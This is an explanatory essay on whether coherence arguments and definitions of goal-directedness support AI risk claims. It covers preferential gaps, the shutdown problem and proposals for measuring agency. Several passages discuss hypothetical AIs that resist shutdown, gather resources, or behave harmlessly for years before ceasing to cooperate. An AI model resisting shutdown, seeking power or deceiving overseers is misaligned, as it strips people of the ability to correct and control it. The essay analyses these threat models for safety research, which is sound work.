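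The philosopher Adam Bales, who examined whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation, raises a further difficulty. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and wants to design a successor with transitive preferences. The successor can't share all three preferences, so suppose it prefers A to C instead. It will then pay to swap C for A, even though the original AI prefers C. So even an agent that knows its preferences are circular may see a disadvantage in every particular way of making them transitive.

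### What inconsistency costs

Wei Dai had asked a related question in 2019, before Grace wrote about coherence. He looked for ways the Arbital thesis that sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent could be false, rather than asking whether it was empty. He found three and attached a warning to each.

No training process can cover every possible sequence of inputs, so an agent may meet a situation very different from any it was optimized for. An inconsistency that never hurt its performance during training may still be there afterwards. Dai warned that training on a broad enough range of situations might produce an agent that explicitly maximizes expected utility. Such an agent would stay coherent in unfamiliar situations, though its utility function might be highly unpredictable there. He thought humans were a good example.

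Consistency also takes computing power. Eric Drexler, a researcher who had proposed ways to get useful work from AI without building a single powerful agent, suggested keeping AI systems safe by optimizing them to use few computing resources. If computing is expensive, removing an inconsistency will often not be worth it. But Dai expected the true cost of computing to eventually fall very low. If developers still treated it as expensive for the sake of safety, the first to stop would gain a huge advantage.

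Finally, an agent's developers may want it to remain incoherent. They may be uncertain about ethics and know of no acceptable way to turn their conflicting values into one utility function. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley had proposed an AI that randomly chooses a subagent, representing one moral theory, to make each decision. Dai worried that such an arrangement might not last. One subagent could use its turn to rebuild the whole AI according to its own theory, or several could agree to merge. And if inconsistency makes AIs less effective, competition could force developers to eliminate it.

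Two of the three warnings are about competition, so the argument again depends on how much incoherence harms an agent in practice. Bales thought it might do less harm than people assume. A possible money pump does no harm unless somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them, and can offer the trades. Coherence also doesn't offer much protection against a determined opponent. Swindlers mostly rely on false information, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. Both methods work against an agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom. The agent could also put the effort of satisfying the axioms into understanding the stock market instead.

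Some successful organizations seem to have accepted the risk. Suppose three company directors must choose between plans X, Y and Z. From best to worst, one ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition between companies, so presumably these cycles seldom cause serious trouble, or voting has benefits that outweigh it. Bales also mentioned evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. More intelligent agents can draw finer distinctions between outcomes, so they have more preferences to keep consistent.

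Agents may be unable to achieve full consistency anyway, as Yudkowsky had accepted. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical theory, because a utility maximizer would have to update its beliefs exactly and search an exponentially large space of possible futures. An agent can use approximations or a coarser description of the world, but then it is coherent only approximately, or only about the distinctions it can represent.

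Bales concluded that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He thought a weaker claim might still hold, namely that the threat of exploitation makes AI approximate a utility maximizer more closely than it otherwise would, particularly in situations it is likely to meet. This claim is close to Grace's position, and it suggests that an AI will be most consistent about the things its environment regularly tests, such as money for a trading program, and may stay inconsistent about the rest.

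### Agents with incomplete preferences

Everyone agrees that the fruit trader's circular preferences can cost it money. Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that a capable agent could violate another axiom, completeness, without losing anything. Such an agent finds some options incomparable, which is different from being indifferent between them.

If someone is indifferent between two options, a slight improvement to either one settles the choice. Someone indifferent between two piles of ten dollars, for example, will pick whichever pile gets an extra dollar. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. A person with such a gap may choose arbitrarily when they have to choose, but that doesn't make them indifferent.

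A gap seems to expose an agent to a money pump. Suppose an agent has the egg and a dollar. A trader offers the album for both, and the agent accepts, since it doesn't prefer what it has. The trader then offers the egg, without the dollar, for the album. The agent doesn't prefer the album, so it may accept again, which would leave it a dollar worse off than when it started.

It may accept, but its preferences don't require it to. It can avoid the loss by following a rule: never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It turned down the egg with the dollar, so it won't take the egg alone. Keeping the album isn't a sacrifice, because it never preferred the egg to the album.

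This rule could force an agent to take something it likes less only if the rule excluded one option and the remaining one was even worse. Both options would then be worse than what the agent had at the start, and an agent that knew which offers were coming would have kept what it had. Thornley's argument therefore assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows the offers in advance, and that it can work out what it would do later. If the agent doesn't know the offers, he would blame any loss on its ignorance, not its preferences.

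The rule has to account for options the agent has already rejected. Wentworth had earlier described agents that trade only for something they strictly prefer. They would keep the egg and the dollar, so they are protected against the trader above. But suppose such an agent has only the egg, and can trade it for the album and then trade the album for the egg plus a dollar. It refuses the first trade and misses the dollar.

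Thornley also checked the theorems that people usually cite. The VNM theorem and Savage's theorem aren't about dominated strategies. Arguments about sure losses from bets restrict an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Wald's complete class theorem, Yudkowsky's favorite, is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. So none of them shows that an agent must maximize expected utility just to avoid such strategies.

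Shah thought this was an odd way to use the word "theorem", since every theorem has assumptions. He stated a small theorem of his own about an agent that can say how much it would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If no sequence of payments can bring the agent back to where it started with less money, then its strict preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but said that ruling out cycles is much less than requiring expected utility. They eventually agreed on the mathematical claim that an agent with complete preferences that avoids dominated strategies must look like an expected-utility maximizer. They still disagreed about whether people had been making a serious error by leaving out the completeness condition. Shah thought the complaint about completeness was the same as his earlier point that no coherence argument shows that an agent must have preferences.

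A critic on LessWrong objected that if an agent has no preference between two goods, someone could swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and the agent would have little reason to refuse. Thornley answered with his rule. The critic then said that a rock also escapes the theorem, because it has no preferences, and asked for an example of a powerful agent whose actual choices were incoherent without being dominated. Thornley replied that a rock is a poor example because it can be described as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. He restated his case with abstract options, but the critic didn't find them concrete enough.

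One commenter pointed out that an agent that won't swap an apple for a banana, or a banana for an apple, can still accept a banana plus $10,000 for its apple. It behaves like a dealer who buys at one price and sells at a higher one, so a gap in its preferences need not mean turning down large gains. Another commenter noted that comparing every pair of options takes time. If closing a gap properly takes a hundred times as much thought, an agent may do better to leave it open. Closing it arbitrarily could make the agent's preferences circular, which would let a trader exploit it.

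One commenter granted most of this but thought that Thornley's agent was very close to an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley agreed that this was true of an agent with a single gap, but pointed out that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that one with many may behave quite differently. He also allowed that a developer who tried to build the most powerful agent possible might well get something close to an expected-utility maximizer. He mainly wanted to refute the idea that an agent built with gaps would later be driven to close them.

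That idea matters because Thornley hoped to use gaps to make AI safe to switch off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes one of Thornley's theorems about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. An agent with no preference either way has no reason to do either. If the agent were merely indifferent, any small advantage on one side would create a preference, but a gap can persist despite such changes.

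Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell argued that agents with gaps in their preferences would still end up playing dominated strategies. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a series of proofs written in 2023, contradicts this. The proofs concern agents that choose among acceptable plans, excluding any plan that was worse than another acceptable one when judged from an earlier point. If these agents also reason backward from the end of a decision problem, they never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when they are uncertain about what will happen.

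This leaves the worry that an agent that keeps refusing anything worse than its past options will gradually behave as if its preferences were complete. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water still has to choose one, and once it starts walking toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will stop. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that this is harmless, because both plans were acceptable at the start and the mule only carried one out. If options appear that the agent never imagined, some gaps in its preferences may close in practice, but it will always treat some options as incomparable. One reader objected that the proposal only moves the problem to the beginning, since an agent that picks a complete plan at the first moment may then act much like one with complete preferences.

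The proofs show that an agent can keep its preferential gaps without suffering a sure loss by its own standards, but not that its developers will be satisfied with it. Thorstad argues that the techniques researchers have developed to stop AI from resisting shutdown considerably reduce its performance. If that is true of agents with preferential gaps, developers have a reason to close the gaps even when the agents do not.

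## What kind of goal-directedness do AI risk arguments need?

Grace and Shah agreed that machines could have goals to a greater or lesser degree, but neither had a definition that would tell an observer how goal-directed a particular machine was. Shah had meanwhile urged people to base the case for AI risk on goal-directedness instead of expected utility, so a lot depended on what the word meant. A definition that could do this job has to meet three requirements:

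- It has to exclude some behavior. Otherwise it is as empty as "maximizes some utility function".
- It has to include the systems people fear, such as a machine that could run a company or a laboratory better than any human.
- It has to support the next step of the argument. Learning that a machine is goal-directed should give people a reason to expect it to gather resources and resist correction.

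Defining a goal-directed system as one that gathers resources and resists correction would immediately meet the third requirement. But it wouldn't help anyone find out whether advanced AI will be dangerous, because asking whether the AI will be goal-directed would then be the same question.

Four simple systems make good test cases for a definition of goal-directedness. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is too cold. Shah's twitching robot moves at random. A chess engine searches for the move that leads to the best position, and a route planner searches a map for the fastest way between two places. None of the four has tried to take control of anything, so anyone whose definition counts one of them as goal-directed also needs to explain why that system is harmless.

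### Predicting behavior in new circumstances

Shah discussed the definition in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the post just before his objection to coherence arguments. He was examining the last step in the argument from coherence to risk, the claim that an AI with slightly wrong goals is dangerous.

The obvious definition is that a goal-directed agent searches through its possible actions and picks the one that scores best on some measure. Shah thought this definition was usually right but had exceptions in both directions. The agent that likes the letter "A" searches and scores its options, yet has no goal in the relevant sense. Many humans have goals, although their brains have no built-in goal that they use to choose their actions.

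He then compared two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses the minimax algorithm, which works through every way the game could continue, assumes that the opponent will make the best reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its move in a table that covers all of the game's few thousand positions. Both programs play the same moves. But if someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the minimax program takes the new rules as an input and plays perfectly, while the other program keeps making the moves in its table and loses to almost anyone.

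This led Shah to a definition based on generalization. A system is goal-directed if people can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve a particular goal. The argument for AI risk needs predictions of this kind. For example, the worry that a robot sent to fetch coffee will stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off, is a prediction about a situation the robot may never have faced.

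The definition works only if it excludes some goals. For example, the goal "carry out exactly this table of moves" predicts what the second program will do under any rules. Shah wanted to exclude goals like that one and include goals like human well-being, but he said he didn't know how to draw the line in theory. One reader offered a partial answer. A definition could require that an agent's standard not depend on what its actions are called. This would exclude the agent that likes the letter "A", which would behave differently if somebody renamed "abstain" to "refuse" and changed nothing else. It would not exclude the twitching robot, because a utility function made to fit the robot can refer to its actual movements.

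Under Shah's restriction, the twitching robot has no goal. The thermostat is a less clear case. If someone leaves a window open in winter, it runs the heating for longer, as we would expect if its goal were a warm room. But if an electrician connects its switch to an air conditioner by mistake, it will cool a cold room indefinitely. The chess engine is a much stronger case, since it finds good moves in positions that nobody has seen. Yet if the rules changed so that giving checkmate lost the game, an engine with the old rules built in would still give checkmate. The route planner finds a way around a closed road, but nobody expects it to object when the driver turns it off.

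So a goal can predict a system's behavior well in some new circumstances and badly in others. The argument about risk depends on whether the predictions still work when people try to interfere with the system. Shah regarded gathering power and resources as a consequence of having a goal, not as part of the definition, because power helps with many different goals. This avoids the circular definition above, but the claim that having a goal leads a system to seek power and resources still needs an argument.

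Shah initially made a further exception. He held that an agent isn't goal-directed if it appears to pursue a goal only because it is deferring to some other agent. An AI that does whatever its overseer would approve of, for example, would not count. A reader asked why "do what this other agent likes" isn't a goal, and said the exception felt like an ad hoc addition to a natural definition. Shah later largely agreed and would no longer describe such an AI as "not goal-directed", though he still thought it was importantly different from one with goals of its own. Accepting the reader's point makes the definition simpler but weakens the inference from goal-directedness to danger, since an AI that wants its overseer's approval may have no reason to resist when the overseer wants to correct it.

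### A fact about the machine or about the observer

Shah also worried that people describe a system as pursuing a goal when they don't know how it works. People once attributed rain and wind to gods, and the complexity of living things to a designer. Now that biologists understand natural selection, they can predict how long evolutionary changes should take, which they couldn't do just by thinking of evolution as trying to maximize reproduction.

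His example from AI was OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. Somebody who knows only that its goal is to win will expect it to handle any tactic. If they also know that it learned by playing against itself, they can predict that certain tactics, such as standing still to turn invisible, never came up in its training and that it will probably handle them badly.

The statement "our best model of this machine is that it pursues a goal" can therefore mean that the model is very accurate, or merely that every other model is worse. In the second case, people should trust the model much less in extreme situations. Shah didn't think anyone would openly argue from ignorance to catastrophe, but he suspected that people sometimes equated superintelligence with pursuing a goal because goals are their default explanation for anything that does interesting things.

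### Fernandez's proposal and the intentional stance

A year later, Fernandez proposed that a system seems goal-directed to someone if they can best predict it by modeling it as an expected-utility maximizer with a particular utility function and beliefs. Shah had proved that a utility function always exists, and Fernandez's proposal concerns when it is useful for prediction.

A utility function may be worth using because it saves effort. One could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is usually better to ask what one would do in its position to win. A utility function can also give a shorter description, but it doesn't for the twitching robot. A program could predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that used Shah's utility function would have to model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement,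 and pick the one with the highest utility. It would be much longer and predict nothing more. Fernandez compared using the longer program to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and did it.

Whether a system is goal-directed depends, in the first version of the test, on what the observer can calculate. In the second, it depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount, because a fixed-length translator can convert programs from one language to another. Fernandez accepted that this was awkward but thought the definition was basically right.

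He didn't mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett, but his proposal is close to what Dennett calls the intentional stance. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes someone playing against a chess computer who wants to predict its next move. There are three ways to do so:

- From the *physical stance*, the player would trace the electrical activity through the machine.
- From the *design stance*, the player would follow the program's instructions, assuming that the computer works as designed.
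- From the *intentional stance*, the player asks which move would be most rational, given the computer's goals and its information about the game.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), a later explanation of these ideas for alignment researchers, illustrates the physical stance with a rock sliding down a slope. The physical stance would be hopeless for predicting the chess computer. Dennett says that even the designers of the best chess computers of 1971 could no longer predict them from the design stance, because the machines had become too complex. A player's best hope, he says, was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human opponent.

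Dennett describes the choice between stances as pragmatic. The same person can take the intentional stance while playing against the computer, the design stance while improving its program, and the physical stance while repairing it. Something counts as an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain and predict its behavior. Dennett doesn't claim that the computer *really* has beliefs and desires, and he points out that the player will make the same predictions whatever they call the things they attribute to it.

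Dennett was willing to take this stance even toward a thermostat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett describes the resulting explanation, in which the thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would achieve this. Bennett suggests that such explanations are useful when a goal unites behavior that no single mechanism unites. For example, an animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different things that it senses. These behaviors share the goal of getting food, but physiology probably won't reveal anything that they all have in common and that the animal's other behaviors lack. The thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because one mechanism explains everything it does. It fails Fernandez's test for a similar reason, since "close the switch below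 65 degrees" is already about as short as a description can be.

The chess engine passes both tests easily, and the route planner probably passes too, because the simplest way to predict its answer is to look for the fastest route. The proposal therefore excludes the right things. Shah questioned the step from passing the tests to being dangerous. He said that many people without technical training, including several of his relatives, have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, and asked whether they should worry that their laptops will take over the world.

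A commenter answered that the definition was also meant to cover mice, and would fail if it implied that mice were dangerous. On this view, a system becomes more dangerous as the optimizer in one's best model of it becomes more powerful. This is reasonable, but it implies that the danger comes from something besides fitting the definition. Shah also said he saw Fernandez's post as compatible with his own, since he had wanted people to argue from goal-directedness and Fernandez was doing that.

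Fernandez argued for the further step. He reasoned that if he knows a system's utility function better than its specific behavior, he can often predict the system best by imagining what he would do with the same goal. For most goals, he would want more computing power, an accurate picture of his surroundings, and protection against being switched off. He thought this was true even of the twitching robot's utility function, if somebody rewrote it as an extremely detailed description of a desired world without mentioning twitches.

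The inference can fail even if the model fits everything people have observed, because the model may still be wrong in the one situation they are worried about. For example, modeling a chess engine as something that wants to win is an excellent way to predict its moves. Someone who wanted very badly to win might also consider bribing the opponent or hiding the off switch, but the engine will do neither.

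### Ngo's six traits

In a 2020 essay on goals and agency, Ngo instead argued that instrumental convergence makes an agent dangerous only if its goals are large enough that things like resources and survival would help achieve them, and if it will pursue those things even when that leads to extreme outcomes. He then asked what kind of agent would do this.

First he distinguished an agent's own goals from the things that evolution, training or a designer selected it to do well. Insects contribute to complex societies without understanding what a society is, because evolution gave them the right instincts. Likewise, a program might gain a lot of power for its owners by trading shares very successfully, without having a goal of gaining power.

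Ngo didn't think existing accounts captured what it means for an agent to have a goal of its own. Expected utility maximization was too broad, as Shah had shown. Dennett's intentional stance helps only if we already have some idea of a system's likely goals. A chess player knows that people built the computer to win at chess, but nobody has comparable knowledge about a neural network with a trillion parameters. An agent can also try to achieve something and do it badly, so Ngo thought people would have to look at how it thinks.

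Evan Hubinger and colleagues had done that in an influential 2019 paper, which defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score high on an explicitly represented objective. Ngo considered this a promising start, but wondered what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The definition also didn't distinguish planners from simpler procedures such as gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which improves them through many small adjustments.

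He proposed six traits instead.

| Trait | What the agent does | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behavior affects the world | A model of physics or language with a sophisticated picture of a world that doesn't include itself |
| Planning | Considers a wide range of plans, including long ones | A question-answering system that considers only plans of one fixed form |
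| Consequentialism | Judges plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who keeps to certain rules whatever the result |
| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or long delayed | An agent that cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Is unified in carrying out the plan it judges best | A group whose members work against each other |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans as circumstances change | An agent that carries on with its first plan regardless |

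"Coherence" here means that an agent isn't internally divided, not that its preferences satisfy the VNM axioms. All six traits are matters of degree, and an agent can have a lot of one and little of another. Ngo offered the list as a starting point and didn't claim it was precise or complete. He also thought the list could apply to groups, so a collection of AI systems might be highly goal-directed even if no member was.

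Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of these traits. A satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around congestion, and may have slight amounts of some others. The twitching robot has none. A chess engine has only some of the traits. Within the game, it plans far ahead, judges its plans by their outcomes, and adapts to its opponent's moves. But it doesn't represent itself as a machine in a room, and its goal doesn't extend beyond the board. Omohundro's chess-playing robot has both of the traits the engine lacks. They connect winning at chess with staying switched on, so the robot resists shutdown.

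An AI with all six traits isn't necessarily dangerous. Ngo pointed out that a highly agentic AI might never seek power if its goal was to remain subordinate to humans, while an AI with only a few of the traits might seek power if it wanted power for its own sake. He also didn't think goals had to be utility functions over world states. An agent could define its goals using any concepts it had, including rules of conduct or ideas about its own thinking. To predict what it would do, people would need to know how it applied those concepts in unfamiliar situations.

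### Five criteria from the literature

In January 2021, Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed what alignment researchers, philosophers and psychologists had written about goal-directedness. They drew out five topics and turned each one into a test for proposed definitions:

- *Restricted goals.* Not every utility function can count as a goal.
- *Explainability.* The more goal-directed a system is, the more a goal should help people explain and predict its behavior, compared with a purely mechanical account.
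- *Generalization.* More goal-directed systems should adapt better when their environment changes.
- *Far-sightedness.* More goal-directed systems should have goals that extend further into the future.
- *A link with competence.* A goal-directed system needs only a minimum of ability to reach its goal, but it should pursue the goal more efficiently as it becomes more goal-directed.

Shimi later stressed that they had found these tests in the literature and weren't endorsing all of them. They wanted anyone proposing a definition to deal with each test or explain why it was wrong.

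Generalization has the longest history. Psychologists and neuroscientists have spent more than 50 years distinguishing goal-directed behavior from habit. Habits are quicker and take less thought than goal-directed behavior, but they don't adjust as well to changes. In a standard experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unappealing. The rat stops pressing if it was doing so to get the food, but continues if it was pressing from habit. The difference resembles the one between Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs.

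Far-sightedness, by contrast, appeared almost only in writing about AI alignment. Dennett's account doesn't depend on how far ahead a system looks, and the psychologists don't emphasize far-sightedness either. The reviewers suspected that alignment researchers include it because the behaviors that worry them, such as gathering resources or deceiving an overseer, benefit a system only later.

The test about competence separates success from goal-directedness. Suppose two robots are trying to reach a charger. One gets there, while the other walks straight toward it but is stopped by a locked door. The second robot is less successful, yet it may be just as goal-directed as the first. A beginner at chess can also want to win as much as a grandmaster does. A system needs some competence for observers to identify its goal from its behavior, but beyond that minimum, success and goal-directedness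 are separate matters.

Efficiency is more closely connected to having a goal, because the intentional stance assumes that a system acts rationally. The reviewers noted a possible exception in *quantilizers*, which the researcher Jessica Taylor had proposed. These AI systems choose at random from a top fraction of their options instead of always taking the best one. Suppose an AI has 1,000 equally likely plans for running a paperclip factory, and the highest-rated one involves seizing the world's steel. A maximizer will choose that plan, but an AI that picks at random from the best 10% has only a 1% chance of choosing it, and will still usually make plenty of paperclips. Efficiency may therefore have more to do with what makes goals dangerous than with having a goal.

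The reviewers rated the intentional stance favorably, but noted that it doesn't specify what a goal is or what counts as a better explanation. They thought this vagueness mattered because people so readily attribute minds to machines. Users became emotionally attached to Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA, which just recognized keywords and turned their statements into questions. Fernandez's version is more definite, but only if somebody can say how simple a utility function has to be. The reviewers considered his proposal and a numerical measure by Kosoy the two most promising. They also rated Ngo's traits favorably, although no other source they read made self-awareness a condition of having goals.

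### Would a good definition vindicate the argument?

Kokotajlo objected to the review's method. He wanted to look for a definition of goal-directedness that made the standard arguments for AI risk work. If there was no such definition, he would welcome that result, because it would mean the arguments were wrong.

Shimi agreed that the research was meant to evaluate those arguments, but he thought it would be extremely hard to prove that *no* definition could rescue them. He bet instead on making precise the cluster of similar ideas that people seem to have in mind when they talk about goal-directedness. Researchers could then check whether the arguments worked for that cluster. If the arguments worked, the problem would be solved. If they didn't, he would take that as strong evidence that they fail in general. Kokotajlo replied that trying hard to find a suitable concept was a better way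 to show that none exists. Even if the arguments failed for Shimi's concept, Kokotajlo wouldn't be fully satisfied until somebody had tried to find one that worked.

Shah sided more with Kokotajlo. He allowed that the five criteria might help guide research, but he would choose the definition that made the argument for AI risk work best. He had commented on a draft that explainability was a reasonable account of what humans mean by goals, but that one couldn't conclude much about risk from the resulting definition. The reviewers answered that human intuitions are probably better calibrated for systems that people can explain in terms of goals, so people should trust scenarios about such systems more. ELIZA's users are evidence against this, since their intuitions about the program were badly wrong.

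The day after the review appeared, Shimi explained why he had given up working backward from the arguments. He had gone through Omohundro's reasons for expecting AI systems to improve themselves and become more rational, and found that each relied on the same property, that a goal-directed system will do whatever clearly makes it better at achieving its goal. That is more or less what people already mean by "goal-directed", so he concluded that the arguments offered no independent help in defining it.

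Ngo thought Shimi was expecting too much of a definition. Philosophers have no formal definition of tables or democracy either, and they can still study which features such things have and how those features interact. He proposed identifying the kinds of thinking that dangerous AI systems would share, finding the traits that contribute a lot to danger and little to usefulness, and then looking for training methods that prevent those traits. Shimi accepted that his distinction between working forward and working backward didn't hold up, but he still preferred to find a basic concept first and then adapt it to AI.

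Shimi predicted that the risk arguments would work for something close to the cluster in the literature. He was much less sure what a system with weaker goals would look like, or whether it could compete with goal-directed ones. Meeting the five criteria doesn't seem to be enough for the risk arguments to apply, though. A chess engine has a simple goal that explains its play, copes with new positions, looks many moves ahead and pursues checkmate very efficiently. It arguably satisfies all five criteria within chess, yet it gives us no reason to worry that it will resist being shut down.

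### Behavior or internal structure

Alignment researchers also disagreed about whether a goal is something inside a system or a pattern in what it does. Dennett's *True Believers* describes a similar disagreement about belief. On one view, whether someone has a particular belief is an objective internal fact that observers can often guess, like whether they have a virus. On the other, it is a matter of interpretation, more like whether they have style or talent.

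In June 2020, Shimi argued that goal-directedness is a property of behavior. He wanted to know whether goal-directed AI systems would be safe and whether they could compete with other designs, and both depend only on what the systems do. Two systems that behave the same way in every possible environment should therefore be equally goal-directed, even if one is a huge look-up table and the other has a little person inside making the decisions. Shimi still thought people should examine a machine's code, because they can't watch the machine in every environment and need the code to work out how it would behave.

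One commenter replied that this got cause and effect the wrong way around. A car's safety depends on how it moves, but its good brakes are one cause of that movement rather than a fact about it. Goals might likewise be a cause of behavior. The same commenter pointed out that an AI without goals could still be dangerous, as nuclear weapons are, by making large and irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop them.

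Another commenter said that behavior can't reveal a goal without some assumption about how the system makes decisions. A chess player who loses every game might be a terrible player trying to win or a very good one trying to lose.

Ngo compared goals to anger. Knowing that somebody is angry helps to predict whether they will punch someone, but anger also includes fantasies about punching people, and a person can pretend to be angry. He thought it would be very hard to define anger by behavior alone. His example from AI was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which combines neural networks with a search through possible continuations of the game. One of the networks can play very well by itself. An observer might struggle to tell this network from the full program, but knowing which one is playing helps to predict its moves in unfamiliar positions.

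Shimi conceded that his argument probably failed, but he still wanted systems that behave identically in every situation to count as equally goal-directed. Ngo considered such cases irrelevant in practice, because he didn't see how anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that always behaved identically but didn't think in basically the same way.

Shimi took a milder position in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* (2021). He argued that people care about goal-directedness because they worry about a certain range of behavior, so describing that range would help even if goal-directedness were ultimately defined by a system's internal structure. He repeated that examining a system's internals is probably the only practical way to tell whether its behavior falls within that range.

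A reader asked about deception, noting that a goal-directed system could temporarily behave in any way it was physically able to. Shimi answered that the system would eventually have to act on its goal to achieve it. This answer preserves the behavioral definition, which covers everything the system will ever do, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to trust the system now. If a machine behaves harmlessly for ten years and then stops cooperating, its behavior as a whole is goal-directed, but nobody could have learned this by watching it for the first nine years.

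Mark Xu developed the structural view in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021), beginning with an analogy from computer science. A nondeterministic finite automaton is a simple abstract machine that may have several possible next states. Any such machine has a deterministic equivalent that gives the same outputs but may need exponentially more states (up to 1,024 if the original has 10). An observer therefore can't tell from inputs and outputs which kind of machine is inside. Whether a machine's behavior is simpler to describe as nondeterministic is a separate question from whether its internal mechanism is nondeterministic.

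Xu thought that goal-directedness had the same two senses. A system is goal-directed in the mechanistic sense if one can separate it into a goal and an optimization process that pursues the goal. The representation of the goal should be fairly compact, and the process should be able to achieve the goal in a broad range of environments. Chess engines and route planners often fit this description well, because programmers write the search separately from the goal. A thermostat has an identifiable temperature setting, but hardly anything that counts as optimization.

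Xu conjectured that the two senses usually go together when goals are complicated and environments are varied. An agent that reliably achieves such goals would then contain explicit optimization, and one that appears to have a simple goal would represent that goal explicitly. He left open whether rules of thumb could work as well as explicit optimization. For example, a robot might get through mazes by following rules of thumb instead of systematically exploring each path and backing up at dead ends.

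Shimi commented that these robots wouldn't behave in the same way in every maze, only in the ones where people had tested them. A robot that keeps one hand on the wall, for instance, will get out of many mazes, but it will circle forever if it starts beside a wall that isn't connected to the exit. The two definitions therefore disagree less than they seem to. Differences in structure matter when they lead to different behavior in some situation, and people care most about the situations they can't safely test.

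Neither approach has produced an accepted definition. LessWrong's reference entry *Goal-Directedness*, last updated in December 2024, allows for both agents that explicitly represent their goals and agents that merely push their environment toward certain states. It describes the concept as still needing formalization. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervening on a system and observing the effects to distinguish the appearance of a goal from mechanisms that actually store and stabilize information about one.

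### From having a goal to seeking power

Xu left far-sightedness out of his mechanistic definition. He thought far-sighted agents were more dangerous than short-sighted ones but not more goal-directed, because their mechanisms could differ only in the number that sets how much they discount the future.

A simple calculation shows how much that number can matter. Suppose a machine that values paperclips can either make one a day forever, or make none for ten days while it builds a second machine and then make two a day forever. If each day counts 0.9 times as much as the day before, starting on paperclips immediately is worth 10 and building the second machine first is worth about 7, so it starts on paperclips. If each day counts 0.99 times as much, the values are 100 and about 181, so it builds the second machine. The machine has the same goal and pursues it in the same way in both cases,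 but it gathers resources first only when it is more patient.

This explains why the proposals differ in how well they support the argument for AI risk. Dennett, Fernandez and Xu mainly ask whether a system has a goal. Their definitions exclude the twitching robot but include the chess engine and the impatient paperclip machine. Anyone using them to argue for AI risk has to add that the system looks far enough ahead and that its goal extends to the world outside its task. Shah's definition supports the step from having a goal to being dangerous if the goal still predicts what the system does when people try to switch it off, but whether it does is disputed.

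Ngo's account comes closest, because he chose his traits by asking which agents would seek power. An agent that understands its own place in the world and plans over long periods can work out that shutdown would prevent it from achieving a large-scale goal. But he also had to add a condition about what the goal is, since an agent with every trait might want to obey. Coherence doesn't guarantee the traits or the goal, since both versions of the paperclip machine satisfy all four VNM axioms.

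## Can goal-directedness be measured?

The criteria in the literature leave a lot to the observer's judgment. Several researchers have tried to replace that judgment with a number that anybody could calculate. They all have to deal with Shah's proof, because a measure that allows any utility function gives every system a perfect score. They avoid this by penalizing complicated goals, restricting what goals can be about, or fixing the goal in advance.

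### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation that compares two kinds of explanation. A device explanation states directly what the system does in response to each input. An agent explanation states a goal, and the observer works out what a system with that goal would do, allowing for some mistakes. The observer gives each kind a probability of one half to begin with and then applies Bayes' rule:

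P(agent | behavior) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

Here *G* is the probability that the agent explanations, averaged together, assign to the behavior, and *D* is the same for the device explanations.

Simple explanations count for more in these averages. In the most general version, each extra bit in a description halves its weight. A utility function made to fit the twitching robot therefore starts with a tiny weight, which stays below that of a short device description that predicts the twitches just as well. For the network in AlphaGo that plays well without searching ahead, the goal description gets more weight, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and a device description is an enormous list of numbers. The thermostat is a borderline case because its two descriptions are about equally simple.

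Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. They allowed only four goals, one for each balloon. A device was a table that gave the triangle's next move for each combination of its last move and what was in front of it. There are about 280 trillion such tables.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 900 to one that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a simple device would have been unlikely to get there at all. When it changed course from one balloon to another, the odds favored a device until the researchers allowed agents to switch goals.

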